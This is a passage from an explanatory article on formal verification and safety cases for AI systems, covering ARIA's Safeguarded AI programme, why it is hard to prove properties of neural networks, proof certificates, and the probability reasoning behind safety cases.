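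In 2025, the programme dropped plans to fund a team that would train AI models for this work. According to ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal and now directs the programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for the team would go towards software tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

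Cybersecurity suits formal verification because much of what a proof must describe is software. In an earlier American programme, testers repeatedly attacked systems, including a manned helicopter, that were built with formally verified components. The components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. But Ammann notes that the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system.

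The new programme aims to find out whether AI can reduce that effort. Its website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. This work is close to the use of formal verification that Hatfield-Dodds supported, and much narrower than requiring proofs for all powerful AI.

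ARIA also wants to extend the work to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices. Some of these would resemble the water tank, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and the proof would cover all three together. Ammann recognises, as Dickson had earlier, that people who did not produce a proof need a reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them.

### Why proofs about neural networks are difficult

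Sometimes the proof has to cover the neural network itself, because a checker and a simple default are not enough. Ammann says it may not be feasible to find a direct proof that a neural network controlling a power grid will keep the grid stable.

A tiny network shows one reason. Its input x is between 0 and 1, and it has two internal units that each output x. The network subtracts one from the other, so its output is always 0. A common verification method calculates a range for each unit separately. Both ranges run from 0 to 1, so the method concludes only that the output is between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove the true claim that the output is at most 0.5.

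The proof succeeds if the method treats inputs below and above 0.5 separately. In each half, the two units differ by at most 0.5. But with 100 inputs, dividing every range in two would produce about 10³⁰ cases. Better methods divide ranges only where it helps, though they can still run out of time on a safe network.

Ammann hopes to simplify the search with certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. For example, suppose a controller should bring a temperature back to its target, and x is the distance from the target. The certificate could be x². If a checker can show that every step reduces x² to a quarter of its value or less, the distance at least halves each time, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. The checker only has to analyze a single step, because the result applies to every later step too. A neural network can propose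 the function, and only the checker has to be reliable. But the checker still has to cover every possible x, which remains difficult for large networks.

### Safety cases

Developers can also argue that a system is safe without a complete proof. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that these reports could help AI developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, although questions remain about how to write them.

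A safety case can include a proof. For the water tank, it might combine the proof about the checker with tests of the water sensor and records of past rainfall. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the checker's software differs from the design in the proof, a 1% chance that the sensor is unreliable, and a 3% chance that the rainfall estimate is too low. The chance of at least one of these problems is then at most 4.1%. Perfecting the software would reduce this limit only to 4%, while fitting a lid to keep out the rain would reduce it to 1.1%.

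Evidence from tests is easy to overrate. A self-driving car that fails on average once per million miles would have a 37% chance of travelling a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, assuming that failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a car that passes this test probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, but the test would have to cover about three million miles to reduce the 37% chance to 5%. The result may also stop applying if other drivers begin to behave differently around such cars.

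Some safety cases argue that an AI system is not capable enough to cause serious harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. These arguments depend on tests of a particular model, so developers have to revisit them whenever they release a more capable one. The proof about the water tank would still apply to a more capable controller, because it does not depend on what the controller can do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to save work in other cases too, since they could reuse specifications and verification methods for new systems. But for a general-purpose chatbot, someone would first have to write a specification that covers the harms its answers might cause.
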